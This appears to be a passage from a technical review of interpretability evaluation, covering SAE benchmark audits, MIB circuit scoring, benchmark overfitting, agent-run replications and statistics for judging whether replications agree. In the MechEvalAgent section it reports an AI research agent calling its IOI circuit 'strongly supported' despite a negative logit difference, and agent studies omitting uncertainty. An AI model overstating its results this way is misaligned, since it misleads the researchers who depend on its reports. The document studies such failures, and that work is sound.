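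Researchers shouldn't copy thresholds from one SAE to another without checking them. Chanin says *s* varies up to about twofold between SAEs, but the audit's own tables show a much larger difference. For SCR with 500 latents, *s* was 0.007 in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.060 in one for GPT-2 small. Measuring *s* again for each SAE is practical, since a full SAEBench run takes just under two hours per SAE on a consumer graphics card, after two and a half hours of one-off setup.

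For a claim that one architecture beats another, *s* has to be the standard deviation across SAEs trained from different seeds.

### SAEs with known features

To test whether a score tracks SAE quality, researchers need SAEs whose quality is known. They can't get these from a real language model because nobody has a list of its true features.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations instead. Each activation is the sum of about 34 active features, drawn from 16,384 that each have a random direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some features can be active only when a parent feature is, as "dog" would require "animal", and a few are far more common than the rest. An SAE trains only on the sums, and its latents are then compared with the true features. The benchmark reports the average cosine similarity between matched directions and the F1 score, which combines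 precision and recall, for whether each latent is active when its matched feature is.

No SAE scored above an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression probes trained on the 4,096 most common features. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best, but their latents matched the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs got better at reconstruction and worse at finding features. This supports the main finding of SAEBench without relying on any of its metrics.

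The artificial data make the task easier for SAEs because every feature is a straight direction by construction. However, the SAEs have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which makes the task harder. This mismatch is deliberate, since real SAEs are probably too small as well. The family tree of features may also favour Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested groups suit it. They kept their lead when the tree was deeper, but the published variations don't include a version with no tree. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to imitate.

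For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Chanin added an oracle, an artificial SAE that contains exact copies of the 4,096 most common features and activates them at the right times. A valid metric should rank the oracle first, but SCR with *N* = 10 ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

A plausible reason is the fixed number of latents. In these tasks the unwanted concept consists of one or two true features, so the oracle needs only one or two latents for it. Removing ten also removes at least eight others, some of which the probe may need. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten latents loses only that concept, so it can score higher.

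The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the true quality of the 35 trained SAEs, measured by how well their directions match the features.

| | *N* = 10 | *N* = 100 | *N* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

With 500 latents, better SAEs got worse SCR scores. TPP looks acceptable at that setting, but its scores correlated even more strongly with SAE quality (0.71) when the tasks used rare features that the SAEs weren't expected to contain.

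Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 on single features. But the task became too easy with 16 latents, where nearly every SAE scored above 99% even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

SCR is partly defensible at small *N*. A correlation of 0.65 is respectable, and a real concept such as gender may well involve more than two features, which would make removing ten latents less excessive. Chanin answers that the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 on other versions of the artificial data. Each of those figures comes from only five trained SAEs, too few to establish a rank correlation of any size, so the oracle result is the stronger objection to SCR.

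### Scores that fall during training

An SAE should generally improve as it trains. Chanin scored four SAEs for Gemma 2 2B at 28 points during 1.5 billion tokens of training. Reconstruction, sparse probing, autointerpretability and RAVEL disentanglement improved. TPP fell in all four SAEs when *N* was 50 or more. SCR with *N* = 10 fell in both ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. In one of them, it fell by about 0.065 per billion tokens, twice the smallest reliable difference.

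Given the oracle result, a bad metric is a more likely explanation for the falling score than a worse SAE, and Chanin's advice to stop using SCR and TPP is sound. The falling score alone wouldn't prove that the metric is bad, because an SAE could get better at reconstruction while getting worse at separating concepts, as is known to happen through absorption. Faulty code is an unlikely cause, since Chanin's scores for a public SAE agreed with the official ones to within 0.012 on every metric except SCR with 500 latents.

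Chanin next tested whether the metrics can separate similar designs, training four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and splitting the variance of every score among the variant, the training seed and the moment of measurement. Only seven of 34 metrics had more than 20% of their variance due to the variant, a share that pure noise would reach less than once in a thousand times. Three of the seven are closely related measures of reconstruction, and a fourth is the share of latents that are ever active. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement.

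For sparse probing with one latent, 71% of the variance came from the training seed and 5% from the variant. Scoring each SAE more times would not reduce the variance from the training seed.

This part of the audit is limited evidence against the metrics, because the four variants differ in one minor setting and may be about equally good, in which case even a perfect metric wouldn't separate them. The metrics as a group also contain some signal, since nine of them had a consistent winner across training seeds and chance alone would have produced only about two. When Chanin compared SAEs that differed more, the metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar ones. SAEBench can therefore detect a large improvement, but most published improvements are small.

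Excluding SCR and TPP would remove two of Matryoshka SAEs' five wins. They still win on absorption and RAVEL, score at or near the top on sparse probing, and do best on the artificial data, so the case for them would be weaker but still good.

Chanin recommends sae-probes as the most reliable of the metrics, but it has a blind spot that matters to anyone who wants to steer a model. As a check, Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that every latent had the wrong direction:

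| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Probing and autointerpretability depend only on when latents are active, so neither penalizes an SAE for useless directions, but RAVEL does. A sensible minimum is therefore to report reconstruction, sae-probes and RAVEL disentanglement together, and to do so at several levels of sparsity, as Karvonen and colleagues advise. The random column shows that an SAE that has learned nothing scores roughly 0.745 on sae-probes.

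SAEBench doesn't seem to have dropped or repaired SCR or TPP since May 2026. The description of its software package, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, lists both alongside the newer sae-probes version.

### SAEs against simpler methods

To show whether any SAE is worth using, a comparison has to include methods that do the same job without one, not just other SAEs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes trained on SAE latents with logistic regression on the raw activations. It covered cases where latents might be expected to help, such as scarce data, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse in all of these. The sae-probes metric, which is the most dependable score for an SAE, grew out of this study, so it is based on a task where SAE probes do worse than logistic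 regression.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for steering, which aims to make a model's output express a chosen concept. SAE latents did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt and worse than a difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They chose and labelled the latents with a supervised procedure, and SAEs then came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. The earlier result was therefore partly due to not finding the right latents, and the benchmark had scored the SAE together with the method of choosing latents. But relying on labels gives up the main attraction of SAEs, which is that they find concepts nobody has labelled. A researcher who already has labelled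 examples can use a difference in means instead.

None of this rules out SAEs for exploration, where there is no label to train a probe on. But a paper proposing an SAE for detection or steering should report the score of a plain probe or a prompt in the same table. SAEBench partly does this by including principal components as a baseline in its charts, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several of its tasks. On RAVEL, for example, a supervised method scores 0.87, while the two public SAEs above score about 0.70.

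### MIB and circuits

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compare different kinds of method on IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and ARC, the school science test. They use four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and a small model they trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Every prompt has a fixed partner for patching, which removes one of the choices that make circuit studies hard to compare.

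The circuit track avoids the arbitrary cut-off by scoring circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them. For each size *k*, it measures faithfulness *f* on a scale where 0 means that everything is ablated and 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. The main score is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

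(A second score, for researchers who care only about components that help with the task, is the area under the curve.)

The table gives CMD for some of the methods. The last column covers the known circuit and instead gives an AUC for distinguishing the circuit's edges from all other edges, so higher is better.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Easy ARC, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
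| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with a varying input performs best on average, though several other methods are close. Exact patching performed worse than they expected on Qwen. It was so slow that they used fewer examples, and it tests one edge at a time, which can miss the effects of removing many edges at once.

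The area weights all sizes equally, so small circuits contribute very little to it. Half of the range it covers consists of circuits with more than half of the edges, which are too large to count as circuits in the usual sense. The random baseline shows the effect, since a method whose circuits recover nothing until they include half of the edges, and everything when they include all of them, scores exactly 0.75. A method that failed completely up to 2% of the edges and was perfect from 5% onwards would score about 0.03, level with the best methods on GPT-2 small, even though none of its circuits with 650 edges or fewer worked. The faithfulness curve itself is more informative for anyone who wants a small circuit.

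Only the known circuit lets us check the methods against a correct answer, and on it the method that did best on CMD ranked below both plain EAP and the other form of EAP-IG. This ranking could easily be noise. Random scores should average 0.5, but three random seeds averaged 0.44, so gaps of several hundredths may mean little on this model.

Apart from that average over three seeds, MIB's main results include almost no information about uncertainty. The tables have no error bars, and the best method in each column is in bold even when the runner-up is 0.01 behind. IOI has 40,000 examples, enough for precise paired confidence intervals. Precise intervals are harder to get on the multiple-choice task, which has 260 questions split between training, validation and two test sets. Even with 100 questions in a test set, an accuracy of 77% would have a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 84%.

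### MIB and causal variables

The other track is about finding where a model stores an intermediate quantity, such as the 1 carried in an addition. To test a claim that certain directions hold the carry, a researcher copies their values from a sum without a carry, such as 30 + 47, into one with a carry, such as 17 + 25. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

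Distributed alignment search did best. It uses the researcher's hypothesis to learn new directions, while the other methods select from existing ones. For the order of the answers in the multiple-choice task, for example, average accuracy across the layers of Gemma 2 2B was 77% for alignment search, 63% for individual neurons, 51% for SAE latents and 44% for swapping the entire activation. SAE latents were no better than neurons on most of the tasks. Every method did badly on the carried 1, and no better than chance on Gemma, perhaps because these models don't carry the 1 at all.

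Mueller and colleagues also report each method's score at its best layer, but these scores are much less useful. In Gemma, swapping the entire activation gets 100% on the answer itself at its best layer, so no method can do better. The SAEs were public ones, and their poor results may not hold for SAEs trained in other ways.

Other teams then competed on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects both worked particularly well for circuits. So measuring variation can improve a circuit as well as describe it. In the causal variable track, non-linear methods brought substantial gains. These methods are more flexible, so it is especially important to check their gains against a model with random weights.

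### Tuning to the benchmark

Common tasks and published scores make it much harder for researchers to choose a weak baseline or a dataset that favors their method. They also let others find errors in the metrics. Chanin could audit SAEBench in a few months of work because its code, SAEs and results were all public. Probably no one would have audited a metric that one team invented for a single paper.

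An error in a shared benchmark affects everyone who uses it. Every team that chose a design by its SCR score between 2025 and 2026 may have moved in the same wrong direction.

Even when the metric is valid, repeated use of a benchmark also inflates the best submission's score, just as selecting the best of many latents inflates its score. With 20 equally good versions and a standard error of 0.01, the top score exceeds the true score by about 0.019 on average, whether the versions come from one team or from 20 teams on a leaderboard.

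MIB has a private test set, whose IOI prompts use names and objects that don't occur in the public data. This stops people from fitting the test examples directly, but they can still submit 20 versions and keep the best, so a paper should state the number of submissions. SAEBench users can build a similar safeguard because sae-probes has 113 datasets. A team could tune its SAE on 60 of them, chosen at random, and report the final design's results on the other 53, with three training seeds and a plain logistic regression as a baseline.

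## Repeating a published study

Held-out datasets protect against tuning, but the score still comes from the team that built the method. Other researchers can check a published result in three ways, each of which exposes different failures.

| What they do | What stays the same | What a failure can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run the authors' code | Model, prompts and analysis | Bugs, missing files, or steps that the paper left out or described wrongly |
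| Repeat the study with new data | Model and claim | A result that depended on the original prompts |
| Test the claim in another model | Claim | A result peculiar to one network |

Re-running a study's code on the same prompts is the weakest test of its result, because a flawed analysis will return the same flawed number. It should also give the closest match to the published result. For example, a re-run on GPT-2 small should reproduce an average logit difference almost exactly, while new prompts will change it by roughly the amount expected from its standard error.

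A claim that fails in another model may still be true of the original one. Researchers also have to decide what would count as the same result in another model, since head numbers don't correspond between models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed the IOI circuit through the training of Pythia models of several sizes, and found that the algorithm stayed much the same while individual components changed. The study therefore replicated the algorithm but not the list of heads.

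### What an agent found in 30 studies

*The Story is Not the Science* (February 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that run a study's code, repeat the experiment without seeing the final report, and check whether the finding holds for a new model or new inputs. The test covered 30 interpretability studies, 10 written by human researchers and 20 produced by an AI research agent. Half of the AI agent's studies redid known work such as the IOI circuit.

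Over 90% of the studies failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, meaning whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together. The first figure overstates the problem, because a study failed a check if any of three runs failed it. The reproducibility checks also cover repetitive code, and human reviewers agreed with only 30% to 40% of those verdicts. The failures also include crashes that the research agent fixed in its next block of code.

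Some failures were serious. One human-written repository had no code for the probing and attack experiments in its paper. An agent-written IOI study concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the model's, meaning that on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the correct one.

The most common coherence failure was not reporting uncertainty or significance for the main results. All 20 agent-written studies failed this check, as did four of the ten human-written ones. Ten human-written studies are far too few to estimate the field's pass rate (the 95% interval is 31% to 83%), but direct counts like this are rare.

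The human reviewers found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, plus 51 that the reviewers had missed. The reviewers needed an average of 2.2 hours per study, so it makes sense to use an agent for a first pass, but it is a poor replacement for a reviewer. For example, only a human noticed that a result of +0.13 came from a single task instead of the average over all tasks.

Passing the generalisation checks is weak evidence of generalisation, because one successful example was enough and the agent had up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset.

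### Is 0.72 a failed replication of 0.66?

One agent-written study looked for the circuit that completes acronyms and reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for it. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three of its runs. The study failed the check because this 9% deviation exceeds the 5% that the checklist allows.

The three runs applied the same calculation to the same data, so they aren't independent evidence. They show only that the discrepancy wasn't a mistake in one run. It arose because the original code used only the first 20 examples, an undocumented limit, while MechEvalAgent followed the instructions and used the whole dataset.

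The study gave no interval, but the sample size is enough for a rough one. The usual method for a correlation *r* from *n* examples converts it to a scale on which its error is nearly normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For 0.66 and 20 examples, converting the ends back gives 0.31 to 0.85. Even if the correlation over the full data is exactly 0.72, a random 20 examples would miss it by more than 5% about three-quarters of the time. (This assumes independent and roughly normal data, and the first 20 examples may not resemble a random draw.)

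So 0.72 is no evidence against the circuit. The real fault MechEvalAgent found is the undisclosed subset, not the size of the gap. The 5% rule is far too strict for a fresh sample of 20. It is too lenient for a re-run on identical prompts, where a 4% change would point to a bug or an unstated setting.

A fixed tolerance causes the same problem on a larger scale. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could each reproduce one number from each of 100 machine learning papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights, and the best rate without code was 15%. Claude, GPT and Gemini were excluded because of cost, so stronger agents would probably do better. Of the 400 attempts, 73 succeeded. In another 76, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance, and Salunkhe and colleagues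 can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the seed and hardware caused the difference. If the papers had reported the spread across seeds, many of those 76 would be easier to classify.

### Published circuits as a test for agents

An obvious test of an agent meant to do interpretability research is whether it can reproduce published human findings. In March 2026, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and had it design experiments to work out what each component does. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones.

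The agent's scores looked competitive, but a simpler system that received one fixed set of results and could run no experiments scored about as well, so better research did not raise scores on this test.

Some published answers were also incomplete. Earlier work had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them (95% interval: 34% to 50%). The head may behave differently on IOI sentences, so the label could still be right there. But an agent that accurately described the mixed behaviour could lose marks for it.

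Models may also remember the published result. When asked about the IOI circuit without any experimental results, Claude listed attention heads by number and gave their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the answer. For other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled values into its experimental results for IOI. Accuracy hardly changed until scrambled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. The fall shows that the agent was using the results, since scrambling them would not have affected answers drawn from memory alone. It is less clear why accuracy held steady before that. Memory may have filled the gaps, or the pattern may still have been visible through the noise.

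Whether an agent's result matches a published circuit is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent can do research. A simple control is to have the agent's underlying model answer without any experiments and report that score next to the agent's. A better test would use copies of the studied model trained from other seeds, such as those in PolyPythias, where memorised head numbers are useless. The agent could still guess the heads' roles, so this test would need the control as well.

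Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's output changes. If the heads do the same job, the output should change little. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published grouping of the IOI heads scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. The measure can test which heads belong together, but not whether a description of what they do is correct.

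### Induction heads

Induction heads are probably the field's best replicated finding. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Lovelace" and makes it more likely as the next word. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied these heads in 34 models at Anthropic for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), and invited outside researchers to publish their own results alongside the paper.

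Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer models, and Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. To test the explanation of how these heads work, the Redwood team replaced a head's attention with the idealised pattern and measured how much of the damage from removing the head was undone. The replacement undid 99% of the damage for the previous-token head, which induction depends on. For the induction head itself, it undid about 65%, or 75% when the rule also covered longer matches. The simple description is therefore right but leaves out part of what the induction head does.

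More recently, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found them in all eight small open models it examined. The top head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on a test of attention to the right token. A random head would score about 0.01.

Olsson and colleagues' broader suggestion, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, has held up less well. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many readers took the claim to cover few-shot learning, where a model learns a task from examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested both kinds of learning in 12 models and found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on "function vector" heads, whose output carries a compact summary of the task.

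Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy at first, but some of them also scored highly as function vector heads. When those heads were left in place, removing the other induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. On the original measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models got larger. These results support the original measurement but mostly not its extension to few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the choice of metric explains most of the conflict.

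### Facts against copying

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple", and GPT-2 small nearly always copies. Multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work in all three ways. The original paper said that the models answered every prompt correctly when the false statement was absent, but the re-run showed that GPT-2 small did so on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After they filtered the prompts properly, the main findings held in both original models, and the two heads raised the factual share from 5% to 46%.

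Tests with new prompts showed a narrower result than the original study suggested. Over half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, where product names often contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". In most other subject areas, the model still mainly copied after the intervention. The factual share also varied with the word that replaced "Redefine", from 31% for "Review" to 50% for "Validate".

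The effect was much weaker in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Adjusting the most influential heads raised the factual share only from 15% to 22%. Either the function is spread over more heads in that model, or the method for finding those heads works less well there.

### Deciding whether two results agree

Suppose an original study reports a recovery of 0.60 for a head and a replication on independent prompts gets 0.43, each with a standard error of 0.05. The 95% intervals, 0.50 to 0.70 and 0.33 to 0.53, overlap, so many readers would say the studies agree.

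But overlap requires both estimates to be wrong in opposite directions at once, which is less likely than either error alone. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of squares, so the interval for the difference is

$$(x_1 - x_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

The difference between the two estimates is 0.17 ± 0.14, so its 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.31 and excludes zero. When two estimates have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.77 is already significant at the 5% level. Checking for overlap therefore misses significant differences between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors.

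Checking whether the new estimate lies inside the original study's interval is too strict a test because it ignores the replication's own error. With equal standard errors, it would wrongly fail 17% of perfect replications.

An interval for the difference that includes zero doesn't prove agreement either, because a tiny replication would nearly always pass. A better procedure is:

1. Before running the replication, choose a margin, the largest difference that would leave the claim intact.
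2. Compute the interval for the difference, using templates or seeds as units where the claim requires it. If both studies used the same prompts, take the differences prompt by prompt.
3. If the whole interval is within the margin, the results agree. If the whole interval is beyond it, they disagree. Otherwise the question is unresolved.

With a margin of 0.10, the example is unresolved. The two results differ, but perhaps by too little to matter, and more prompts would help settle this. The replication may still support the claim by itself, because a head with a recovery of 0.43 has a clear effect. Some drop is also expected, since results picked for their size tend to shrink on retest.

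The factual share after the intervention on GPT-2 small shows why the margin matters. If the original 50% came from 10,000 independent prompts, it exceeds the replication's 46% by 3.9 percentage points, with an interval of 2.2 to 5.5. The replication would count as a failure under a significance test but as a success with a margin of ten points. Success is a sensible verdict, since both studies found a rise of more than 40 points.

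The same calculation can show that an effect is absent. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested whether small open models plan rhymes at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that was identical except for the word setting the rhyme. The next line switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch. The difference is 0.6 percentage points, with an interval of about −0.1 to 1.2. In the original study, steering made Claude end its line with the injected word in 70% of tests, so this result rules out an effect of similar size for these prompts. The true interval is wider, because the lines come from only seven pairings of poems. Jacopin describes the planning site as "not recovered" instead of refuted, which is right for a test in a much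 smaller model.

### When the original has no interval

The best remedy is to re-run the original code and bootstrap its prompts or templates. If that isn't possible, the paper may still report enough to estimate the uncertainty. A replicator can compute a Wilson interval from a percentage and a count, or a confidence interval for a correlation from its value and the sample size, as in the acronym study. For an average, the replicator can estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the new data by the square root of the original number of independent prompts.

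If even that number is missing, the replicator can calculate how imprecise the original would have to be to explain the gap:

$$SE_{\text{needed}} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{1.96}\right)^2 - SE_{\text{new}}^2}$$

For 0.60 and 0.43, with a new standard error of 0.05, the answer is 0.07. If recovery has a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts, an original study with 32 or fewer independent prompts would have been at least that imprecise. A reader who knows that the authors used a handful of templates can then reasonably put the gap down to chance. (If the quantity under the root is negative, the replication's own error is enough to explain the gap.)

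Repeated searches for a circuit in the same model often return different edges. The replicator should therefore run the search several times and check whether the original circuit overlaps with the new circuits about as much as the new circuits overlap with each other.

Some results have no number to compare with a replication. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeated parts of Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and replicated the results qualitatively. This shows that similar latents exist in another model, but a few good examples can't show whether they are as common there.
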